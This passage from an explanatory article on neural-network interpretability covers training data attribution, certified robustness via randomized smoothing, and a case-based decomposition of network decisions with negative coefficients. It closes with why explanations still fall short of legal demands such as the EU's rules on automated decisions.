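Researchers can test such scores directly by retraining the network on different subsets of the data and comparing its actual outputs with the predicted ones. TRAK averages over several networks because estimates from a single network are noisy. *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024) interviewed ten practitioners and identified developers, rather than the users of a model, as the main audience for training data attribution.

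Certified robustness is the most rigorous case. It divides the margin, the gap between the largest logit and the next largest, by L, the steepest slope of the margin anywhere. No change to the input smaller than the result can flip the label. Using the slope at the input instead of L only estimates the distance to the decision boundary. For deep networks, the known upper bounds on L are usually far too loose for this guarantee to be useful.

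Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter found a way round this in 2019. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times and take the most frequent label. With two classes, if that label occurs with probability p, no change shorter than

σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. At (0.5, 3) with σ = 1, the hand-built network answers "class 1" with probability Φ(0.5), so the radius is 0.5, the exact distance to the boundary.

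On ImageNet, they certified the correct label against any change of length up to 0.5 for 49 per cent of test images. Spread evenly over a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of length 0.5 alters each colour value by about a third of one step on the 255-step brightness scale. The certificate applies to the noisy classifier, not the original network, and because p is estimated by sampling, it holds with high confidence rather than certainty. A patient could learn from it how much the scan could change without affecting the label, but not what in the scan led the network to that label.

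The newest example is a method for expressing a decision as a sum over past cases. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?*, fit a linear model to a network's hidden representation φ(x). Its score for an action a is

Σᵢ αᵢ(x)rᵢ(a), with αᵢ(x) = φ(xᵢ)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ(x),

where rᵢ(a) is how well action a turned out in past case i, and Φ has the representations of all the past cases as rows. The coefficients have the same form as in TRAK, with representations in place of gradients. Subtracting the scores of two actions shows which cases favoured one over the other.

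In the theory that inspired the method, each αᵢ is the relevance of a past case and cannot be negative. A negative coefficient would make a case count towards the opposite class. For example, suppose the representation is the horizontal coordinate, the past cases are at −1, 1 and 2, and the new point is at 1. The coefficients are then −1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. If the case at −1 belongs to class 0, scored as −1, it contributes +1/6 in favour of class 1. The sum is correct, but it would be odd to call that case a relevant precedent.

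In an electricity-market bidding task, Yan and colleagues found negative coefficients for all 250 inputs they examined, so the case-based reading failed for every one. The fitted model's top choice still led by enough to guarantee that it matched the network's for 95.5 per cent of inputs in bidding, 91.9 per cent in predicting income and 79.9 per cent in predicting credit default.

In an artificial task where the contribution of each case was known, the recovered contributions had a correlation of 0.60 with the true ones. For influence functions, an older way of estimating the effect of training examples, the correlation was about zero. The formula requires only a representation with no redundant coordinates, so little can be learned about a network from the mere existence of such a decomposition.

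### Why the gap persists

Most of the theories predict averages, whereas someone affected by a decision wants an explanation of one input in words such as "shadow". The mathematics of bounds, training flows and stretching does not define such words. Concept vectors get their meaning from example images that a person chose, and the features of sparse autoencoders usually get theirs from descriptions that another model wrote. The theories do not cover either way of assigning meaning to numbers, and only experiments can check whether the meanings are correct.

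Wilming and colleagues add that nobody has formally stated the problem that explanation tools are supposed to solve, so developers can choose a quantity that is easy to compute and leave users to interpret it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces many known failures to this mismatch between what a tool computes and what users take it to mean. For example, a gradient is uninformative where the output has levelled off, and blanking out patches produces images unlike any the network has seen. Stating the question first would prevent some of these errors, but it would not supply the correct answer for a real photograph, so the strictest tests still use artificial tasks.

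Legal requirements for explaining automated decisions are closer to a contrastive explanation than to a saliency map. Under EU data-protection law, people subject to certain fully automated decisions can demand meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about an automated credit assessment, that disclosing a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that a company might explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. The EU's AI Act of 2024 provides for a right to a clear explanation of the role that certain high-risk systems played in a decision, and American lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit. The court expects companies to explain the procedure they actually applied, but neither its ruling nor these laws set a test for whether a tool's account is faithful to the network.
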